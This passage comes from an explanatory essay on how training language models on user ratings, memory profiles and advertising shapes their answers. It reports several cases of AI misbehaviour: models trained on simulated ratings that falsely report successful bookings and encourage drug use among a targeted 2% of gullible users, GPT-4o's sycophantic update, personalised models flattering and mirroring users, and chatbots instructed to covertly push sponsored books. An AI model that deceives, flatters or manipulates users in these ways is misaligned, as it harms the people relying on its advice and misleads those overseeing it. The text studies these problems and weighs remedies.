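A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, but training a language model on users' reactions can change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores come from users, anything that gets a thumbs-up becomes more common, regardless of why users gave it.

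In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to report a successful booking. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them. It had already been through safety training and at first behaved acceptably in nearly all of these situations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

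Not everyone would reward bad advice from a therapist, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so and the rest rewarding sound advice. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and treated the others properly. It told them apart by a description of the user in its input, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced that hint with other differences. A stored user profile could supply the same kind of cue.

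Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data did little to reduce it, even when three-quarters of the training material was safety data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Published tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) often showed no change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the harmful model scored the same as the original.

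The experiments used simulated users in situations that the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The models had at most 27 billion parameters and are small and old by 2026 standards. The results show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it does so in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues reply that training can produce harmful answers even if only a small minority of a company's many users reward them, and it is hard to believe that no such minority exists.

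Meta has tested a milder version on real people. Users of its assistant can press on a reply and add a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as part of the score when training the assistant. They trained three versions, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of them.

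| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began saying goodbye too soon. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so farewells earned hearts, and the version with the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had not finished. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on session length would probably have almost the opposite effect, so different measures of engagement can lead to different failures. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling true statements from false ones.

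The helpfulness score came from another model, trained on the judgments of paid annotators, so the 16% fall does not directly measure harm to users. A company could also choose the 0.1 weight, as Han and colleagues recommend, and accept a small loss. But knowing how high to set the weight requires a separate measure of helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly found it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

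The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that scored the model during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not describe an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

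The decision to release the update may be more instructive than the training. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated test results were generally good too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A company that uses ratings to decide which version to release is optimising for them to some degree, even if it keeps them out of training.

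OpenAI reversed the change within days and published an explanation, which gives some support to the view that platforms' and users' interests largely coincide. But the fault was easy to see because the model flattered everybody. If it had flattered only the most receptive 2% of users, most users would have had nothing to complain about, and a test that averaged over all users might have missed it.

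### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

Two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on the common explanation that models flatter people because people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by Meta researchers, examined three large datasets of people's choices between answers. An AI grader rated how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user was right.

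Developers use most collections of this kind to train models to produce the sort of answer that people chose. The researchers therefore measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection made by paid workers for Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement appeared where agreement was warranted, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly.

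The exceptions are large, though. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters use a chatbot for their own purposes, so they are probably the most similar of the three groups to people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. After learning from example conversations, but before any training on human preferences, each model already scored at least 92% as high on each of three sycophancy tests as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues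 conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame for sycophancy than users' tastes, and point out that developers are also the ones who tend to gain from the extra engagement.

Neither result shows that live ratings are safe, because both studies used fixed sets of judgments, whereas OpenAI added a stream of reactions from its product's own users in April 2025. A weak average preference for agreement can also coexist with serious harm to a few people. In the business-ideas example, flattering everyone lowers the return rate, so a survey would find that users prefer plain answers, but a platform with personal data still gains by flattering one in ten. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreement in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear another view.

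### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Three months after the failed update, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also promised to measure long-term usefulness, not only whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

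OpenAI, however, tracks whether people return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is a better measure than session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people prolong visits on impulse but decide deliberately whether to make them, so a return visit shows that the person expects to gain something. It does not show how much, and it is weaker evidence about people who misjudge the service, like the susceptible users in the example.

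OpenAI wrote, "Our goals are aligned with yours", reasoning that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to use it more and to subscribe. Help plausibly leads to return visits, but it is disputed whether return visits are a sign of help, because people also return to things that flatter them.

It is unclear from the company's other statements how much weight it gives to return visits. Its promise not to optimise responses for revenue is compatible with its December 2026 memo on revenue as long as it doesn't use revenue or usage figures to train models or to choose which one to release. In 2025, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it looked at when testing a new model on users.

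### When engagement tracks benefit

Engagement is most reliable as a measure of benefit when people can judge what they received before they react to it. A programmer who runs the assistant's code soon knows whether it works, and will not come back if it keeps failing. The simulated booking assistant got good ratings for lying because users rated it before they reached the airport. If they had rated it a week later, the lie would have lowered its ratings.

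Negative reactions also seem more reliable than positive ones. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, new users whose share of thumbs-down in first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the assistant in the second week, while those whose share of hearts was ten points higher had 8% higher odds. These are correlations, so they do not show that earning more hearts would keep more people. Han and colleagues found retention much harder to predict from individual replies, and left training on it for future work. That difficulty may have protected users so far, since a company can only train a model towards something it can link to what the model wrote.

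Warmth can also serve users. A person frightened by a diagnosis may need comfort before information, and may rightly prefer the assistant that gives it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that the danger arises when a model trained on approval stops distinguishing emotional support from agreement with the person's beliefs. It cites reports of users who were afraid of what they were experiencing and whose chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation.

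### What better measures would cost

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they want. Social media companies already do this with questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and with "Show less" buttons. Few people answer, so the responses are harder to predict and optimise than clicks. Using them may also reduce revenue, because a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, but the loss could be smaller than companies fear. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which showing people fewer hostile political posts did not reduce how much they liked and shared. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of data on what people say they want can help a platform work out whether longer sessions come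 from value or from moreishness.

In the business-idea example, treating everyone well lowers the return rate from 0.62 to 0.59, a loss of about 5% of return visits. The platform could still pursue returns as a goal. If it maximised returns plus benefit multiplied by some weight, any weight above 0.15 would stop it flattering the susceptible users. But it would have to observe the benefit, which is difficult. A satisfaction survey could easily fail to measure it, since people who enjoy flattery may well report that they are satisfied.

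A company can instead hire people, or use another AI model, to judge whether answers are good. This costs more than counting clicks, and it introduces the judges' own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained using rules that played down the same values. They had picked those values because they expected them to cause problems, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The results therefore support checking the scoring rules rather than giving up on judges. They also suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting.

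Han and colleagues propose an easy change to how a company combines its measures. Their training added the scores together, so the assistant could make up for a less helpful answer by earning more hearts. If hearts counted only once an answer had passed a threshold for helpfulness, the assistant would gain nothing by saying goodbye too early.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' impressions. This means delaying some updates that users would have liked, occasionally by mistake.

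None of these measures shows whether the advice improved someone's life. Stanford HAI argues that judging an assistant with memory requires feedback from the same people over a long period, including on whether the stored facts improved the outcome, whereas current tests measure isolated tasks. For career or financial advice, that could mean asking people a year later what they did and how it turned out. The platform would then hold even more information about them, unless the measurement took place on their own devices and the company received only totals. The Stanford workshop raised this option but did not develop it.

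## Does knowing a user make a system more agreeable or better at challenging them?

Training on users' ratings can teach an assistant to flatter people, and what it remembers about them may add to the problem. Knowing a user well could help an assistant tell them what they want to hear, but it could also help it show them why a new plan is likely to fail for the same reason as the last one. Researchers have studied how models agree with users much more than how they challenge them. They have found that personal information often makes a model less likely to tell users they are wrong, though the effect varies greatly between models.

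### Flattery and mirroring

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations. The MIT-led team asked 38 students at US colleges to take their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, for two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries. The researchers then gave these conversations to other models as context and looked for two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is flattery or undeserved approval, such as telling people they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy is mirroring a person's views, for example by explaining tax policy from a conservative angle to a conservative.

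To measure flattery, the researchers adapted ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. All ten were cases in which forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Five models responded to each dispute without context, with a student's conversation, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of facts extracted from that conversation. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 replies, its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

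| Model | Replies that found no fault, without context | Change with conversation (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation, although it contained less information. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Two other results suggest that the models were not simply working out what each student wanted to hear. Computer-generated conversations that contained nothing about the user raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models. In the two models where the researchers checked, a better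 understanding of a student's personality made no significant difference. Jain suggests in Zewe's MIT news article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

Mirroring depended much more on the individual. Students read two short explanations of a policy on each of ten political topics, one written with their conversation as context and one without, and rated how closely each reflected their own views. Including the conversation made no significant difference overall. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved closer to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%.

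Mirroring is also harder to condemn because the prompt asked for one policy the government could adopt, and many answers are reasonable. Mirroring becomes a problem when someone wants to understand a dispute and gets only their own side.

The study was small, and its memory profiles were simpler than commercial ones, which outside researchers cannot test directly. Llama produced gibberish when given some of the conversations, so the researchers excluded 38% of the conversations for that model. All five models date from 2025. GPT 5.1, the newest, showed no significant increase in flattery, so memory does not inevitably cause it.

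### Separating the profile from the memories

Assistants often use a fixed profile and retrieved memories together, so it is hard to tell which one changes an answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a test called PRISK to separate their effects. They ran 13 models with no personal information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The memories were invented conversations on topics close to the question.

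An AI judge scored how well each model resisted drifting towards the user's preferences. A score of 100 means no drift. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | No personal information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 | 0.4 |
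| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8 | 40.1 | 87.4 | 39.5 |

The profile usually lowered scores more than the memories did. In a statistical analysis on the judge's original five-point scale, a profile lowered the score by 2.08 points and memories by 0.56. Together they lowered it by about 2.3, less than the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, scoring fairly well with either kind of information alone but not with both.

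The researchers then reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. The answer switched sides in 94.8% of cases. This is strong evidence of mirroring, because the question was the same and the model had no new information about A or B.

Personal information also reduced the range of advice. For open-ended questions, the researchers listed the options that would be useful to a particular person and counted how many the model mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of them when it had no personal information and 34% when it had a profile. The options it left out varied with attributes such as the user's gender, age and physical health. This kind of omission is harder to notice than flattery, because a user whose assistant never mentions a career change, for example, has no reason to think that anything is missing.

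PRISK is a stress test whose memories contain nothing that helps to answer its questions. Most of the questions need no personal information, so the test is much better at detecting harm from personalisation than benefit. The PRISK researchers accept that some behaviour they count as a risk, such as adapting to someone's mood, may be welcome elsewhere, for example in a conversation about mental health. Six human annotators agreed with the AI judge's sycophancy ratings about 85% of the time.

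### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where Reddit users had ruled against the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The researchers then studied the effects of this kind of agreement on 2,405 people in three experiments.

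In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read about someone else's dispute and imagined it was theirs.

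People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to see themselves as good, which agreement satisfies without requiring anything of them. Many participants mistook agreement for fairness and called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "honest". Its answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, which may be one reason people felt less need to make amends.

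Some obvious remedies did not help. A warmer or more mechanical tone did not change how people judged their own behaviour. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. There was no neutral version, so some of the gap between their effects may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who was really at fault in the live conversations, and a chatbot that always finds the user at fault is not a good adviser either. The experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a conflict, but they don't show that an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off than having no advice.

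The chatbots in these experiments also had no memory of the people they talked to. Jain and colleagues showed that a stored profile can make models more agreeable, and Cheng and colleagues showed that agreeable advice changes people's judgment. Together, these findings suggest that memory could affect people's judgment by making models more agreeable, but neither team tested the whole sequence.

### Trials of personalised assistants

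Trials in which people used a personalised assistant for days or weeks have found smaller effects than the tests on models might suggest. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another group's received summaries of their earlier sessions, and a third group's received a description of them based on a long questionnaire.

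As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful and competent, at about the same rate whether or not it was personalised. To test over-reliance, the researchers had the AI suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. They did rate their chatbots as knowing much more about them, so the personalisation was strong enough to notice.

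Some exploratory measures did show differences. The rate at which people revealed personal facts grew faster when their chatbot had memory, although they did not report more intimate conversations. The researchers counted an average of 3.34 disclosures in this group and 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People whose chatbot had memory also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions. With so many measures, a few differences of this size could arise by chance, but greater disclosure is worth following up because it would give the platform more data without users noticing they had shared more.

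After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less likely to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That could explain the questionnaire group's response, but not the memory group's, because their chatbot had no memories yet. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the result. Jain and colleagues suspected something similar about their memory profiles. Studies of the effects of personal information therefore need a comparison group whose chatbot gets the instructions without the information.

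A longer trial also found little effect from memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats did not make it more likeable, engaging or helpful. According to Akbulut and colleagues, however, the trial found that memory made people see the AI more as a friend than as a tool.

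The chatbot's manner mattered more than its memory. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship, for instance by expressing feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. People found the eager versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that tested the chatbot for a day would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy that manner a month later. The eager versions also made people sadder about their conversations ending.

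The two trials give some evidence that adding memory does not by itself make people attached or gullible within a few weeks. Neither measured whether the personalised chatbot agreed with people more often, so they do not weaken the findings on sycophancy.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. They had fine-tuned the second on the ratings of everyone in the original study, and the third on the same ratings with an added component for each individual's tastes. The fourth received a written description of the user in its prompt.

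| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with ordinary model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with individual tastes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked. Adding individual tastes raised the rating by only about 1.5 points. The written description lowered the rating, mainly because it led to shorter replies, which people tended to mark down.

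Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for length, people's ratings were about 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, and 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored content. These are correlations from single sessions with a small model, but they suggest that people could prefer disagreement that deals closely with their situation to vague praise.

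### What a useful objection needs

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave their job and open a bakery. Without personal information, the assistant can warn them that many small businesses fail, which they have almost certainly heard before. It could make a more useful objection if it knew more about them.

To challenge a user's plan to open a bakery, a system would need to know the user's goals, because a risk is a weak objection if it threatens nothing they care about. If they want more time with their children, a baker's hours may matter more than the profit. The system would also need to know their reasons. Someone who expects to succeed because a nearby café closed needs to hear about that café, not about bakeries in general. What the user already knows determines where the explanation should start, and their past commitments may reveal a conflict they have overlooked, such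 as a promise to keep their savings for a house.

A stranger could ask for all of this, but the user may not think to mention the promise, especially if they already want the bakery. This is the main advantage of memory over careful questions.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personal information can make models more willing to challenge people (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*). They gave nine models questions with and without an invented description of the user, with details such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of answers. If the description made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would rate the personalised answer higher on any given measure 50% of the time.

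| Situation and measure | Personalised answer rated higher |
|---|---|
| Personal advice: emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice: hedging and deference | 70.0% |
| Personal advice: accepting the user's view of the problem | 26.8% |
| Judging a dispute: accepting the user's view of the problem | 50.9% |
| Debate: openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When giving advice, the personalised models were gentler but more likely to question how the user had described the problem. In a debate, they were more likely to accept the user's opinion. Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference. An adviser can use personal facts to diagnose a problem, while a conversational partner may treat them as a reason to get along. If they are right, a company can't assume that an assistant that challenges people well about their careers will also challenge them well about politics.

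The advice result is encouraging, but nobody checked whether the new view of the problem was better than the user's original one. A model given a profile that includes "anxious" might attribute the problem to the user's anxiety when their landlord is breaking the law. The researchers also attached the descriptions to the questions at random, so the traits had no real connection with the person who had asked.

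Kelley and Riedl found that personal information did not consistently change how models assigned responsibility in moral disputes. Jain and colleagues, who used the same Reddit forum, found that memory profiles made most models more forgiving. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues told their models to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instructions on how to use the personal information, though the two teams also used different models and measures.

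A system that challenges a user at first may give in if the user keeps arguing. Kelley and Riedl wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as a user who wants to get fit without injury but also wants extreme workouts. One AI model played the adviser and another played the user, who kept arguing for the preference over ten rounds. The adviser increasingly gave in. Knowing who the user was did not significantly increase this tendency, but the adviser gave in much more often when the user supported the preference with personal experiences.

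Giving in is sometimes reasonable, because a user's experience can be a good reason to change the advice. "I tried the slow programme and gave up twice" is relevant to which workout will succeed. But the model knew the user's goal throughout and still moved away from it, so storing a goal is not enough to ensure that the model keeps to it.

### Arguing with someone's own reasons

The best-known evidence that an AI model can challenge people successfully comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted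 at least two months.

This supports the idea that a challenge should address a person's own reasons, since believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. But the model needed no stored profile, because participants gave their reasons when asked. The comparison group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, so we can't tell from the result how much of the effect came from tailoring and how much from presenting good evidence.

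Studies differ on how much personal data adds to persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two of them. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles, in areas including marketing and health, were significantly more influential, including on how much people were willing to pay. In the debate experiment that Ireri cites, a model with personal information also had an advantage.

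These results can all be true because the studies used different data for different purposes. Knowing someone's age and party membership gives little insight into why they hold a view on a particular policy, so it may add little to a well-argued case. Personality may matter more in advertising, where a seller can present the same product as exciting to one person and safe to another. But matching a message to someone's personality changes its appeal without improving the argument. The most valuable personal data for helping people think are probably their stated reasons, which an assistant can usually ask for.

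Tailored criticism also suits teaching, since a tutor who knows what a pupil already understands can correct the step that went wrong. Kelley and Riedl cite earlier research in which personalised support helped people produce better creative work. A proper test of an assistant's criticism would follow people long enough to see whether they made better decisions, which none of the trials described here did.

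### Using personal facts without bending the truth

Kelley and Riedl argue that personalisation should ideally change how a model communicates but not how accurate it is. This is a good principle, but a little too strict for advice, because facts about the user should also affect which considerations the assistant raises and sometimes what it recommends. The assistant should not, however, make a claim seem more likely because the user would like it to be true.

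The bakery shows where the line falls. Let p be the chance that it succeeds, G what the user gains if it does, and L what they lose if it fails. Opening it is worthwhile on average if:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose p is 0.4, G is 50 and L is 20, in whatever units the user cares about. The left side is 20 and the right side is 12, so the bakery looks worthwhile. Then the assistant retrieves the promise to keep the savings for a house, which doubles L to 40. The right side rises to 24, so the bakery no longer looks worthwhile. The assistant has used the personal fact properly, because it affects what the user would lose.

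A flattering assistant could retrieve the same history and raise p to 0.6 because the user wants the bakery so much. The left side would become 30 and the right side 16, so the answer would be yes again. Wanting to succeed doesn't make success that much more likely, but ten years' experience as a baker might. A profile can legitimately change p when it contains evidence about the outcome.

Developers could check for this with the reversal test from PRISK, changing only what the user wants and seeing which parts of the answer change. A user's taste should affect a restaurant recommendation but not an estimate of how many restaurants fail.

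An assistant could also make a similar comparison during use. Jain and colleagues suggest that models might detect their own sycophancy by comparing an answer with one written without the user's context. In the bakery case, the assistant would generate both answers and compare their facts and verdicts. If the promise about the house had changed the verdict, the assistant could tell the user so. If it couldn't identify a reason for the change, it could use the impersonal verdict and keep only the personal details that help explain it.

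This would require at least one extra answer per question, so a company might reserve it for important decisions. It would also catch only the sycophancy that the personal information adds. Even without any context, the models that Jain and colleagues tested found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of cases where the Reddit forum did find fault.

A method that takes fewer resources is to have the model consider whether it needs the personal information before it answers. In PRISK, this worked well against irrelevant remarks, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them from 16 to 91 out of 100. It worked less well against sycophancy, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. A model can easily leave out a pointless mention of someone's job, but it has more trouble ignoring a preference it has already read. For factual questions,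 it may be safer not to retrieve the profile.

Jain and colleagues also propose showing users which memories influenced an answer and letting them turn personalisation down. This would help someone who wants a second opinion from an assistant that knows nothing about them. But users would have to suspect a problem to use these options, and many people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the agreeable chatbot was objective.

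### Asking to be challenged

Users could instead decide in advance when they want an assistant to disagree with them. Someone might write, "If I ask about a purchase over £200, remind me of my savings goal and give me the best reason not to buy it." The software would store this instruction and retrieve it when a relevant question came up. ChatGPT's custom instructions already allow something like this.

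Two results from PRISM-X suggest that people would accept personalisation based on their stated preferences. Participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at an average of 74 out of 100 when it used what they had actively told the system, and 53 when it used information such as chat history or inferred psychology. When they reread what they had said two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. A preference for being challenged might be less stable, because it is easier for people to welcome criticism in general than when they receive it.

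The assistant would also have to keep following the instruction at that moment. A user who wants the headphones will argue, and Kelley and Riedl's experiment suggests that the assistant will often give way. The user could therefore say in advance what would justify dropping the objection, such as their current pair breaking or a pay rise. The assistant could then ask whether either had happened. If not, it could repeat the objection once and leave the decision to the user.

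Companies have some reason to neglect a feature that lets users ask to be challenged. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less inclined to return to a chatbot that disapproved of them, so a platform that trains its assistant on ratings or return visits would tend to weaken the assistant's objections over time. The platform could avoid this by excluding from that training any conversations in which the user had asked for a challenge, or by asking for a rating some weeks later.

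### Paternalism and manipulation

Lange objects that making an assistant more confrontational without users' agreement may be paternalistic. Much of this objection goes away if users ask in advance to be challenged, but not all of it, because people change their minds. A goal set in March may be out of date by June. If the assistant treats the old goal as the user's real wish and the new one as a lapse, it is favouring the user's earlier judgement over their current one.

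How an assistant challenges a user also matters. Asking "You told me you were saving for a house; has that changed?" gives the user a fact they can correct, whereas leaving the expensive headphones off the list makes the decision for them. The PRISK results on missing options make this a practical worry, because a model may hide choices from people of a certain age or in poor health without anyone intending it to.

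An assistant that objects only when asked would fail the people who most need an objection. Someone becoming convinced of a delusion, for example, is unlikely to have asked beforehand to be challenged. It seems reasonable for an assistant to object more readily when the possible harm is serious, and to leave matters of taste and ordinary risk to the user.

Knowledge of a user that helps an assistant challenge them effectively would also help it manipulate them. To talk someone out of a bad purchase, an assistant has to find the belief behind the decision and answer it with the argument most likely to persuade them. A seller who wanted to talk them out of saving would do the same. If the user is saving because they fear losing their job, an assistant trying to protect their savings might point out that a pair of headphones would cost them a week's rent, while one trying to make a sale might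 say that people under stress deserve a treat.

Honesty only partly distinguishes helpful challenge from manipulation, because a manipulative assistant can choose true statements that all favour the same conclusion. A useful test is whether the assistant could tell the user why it raised a point and still keep their trust. An assistant that raised a point because the user asked it to protect their savings would pass this test, but one that raised it because the user tends to give in when tired would fail.

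Outsiders would struggle to apply such a test to a single conversation. An assistant could object sensibly to every purchase that earned its owner nothing and stay quiet about those that paid a commission, and each reply would look reasonable by itself. Outsiders could detect the bias only by comparing many conversations, including those where the assistant did not object.

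## Can a platform sell advertising without bending its answers?

Advertising gives a platform a direct reason to bias its answers in ways that look reasonable in any single reply. A sponsored recommendation is one that a third party has paid the platform to make or favour. OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot buy these in ChatGPT's answers. It sells space below the answers instead, and calls this separation "answer independence". Recent experiments show how much a company could gain by abandoning this separation.

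### When the assistant does the selling

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 eBook readers in the US. Each person searched a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle books and chose one to receive. The researchers had randomly selected one in five of the books on display to be "sponsored".

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, or had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. In one persuasive version, the researchers warned people beforehand and put a "Sponsored" label on the books, and in another they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

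| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
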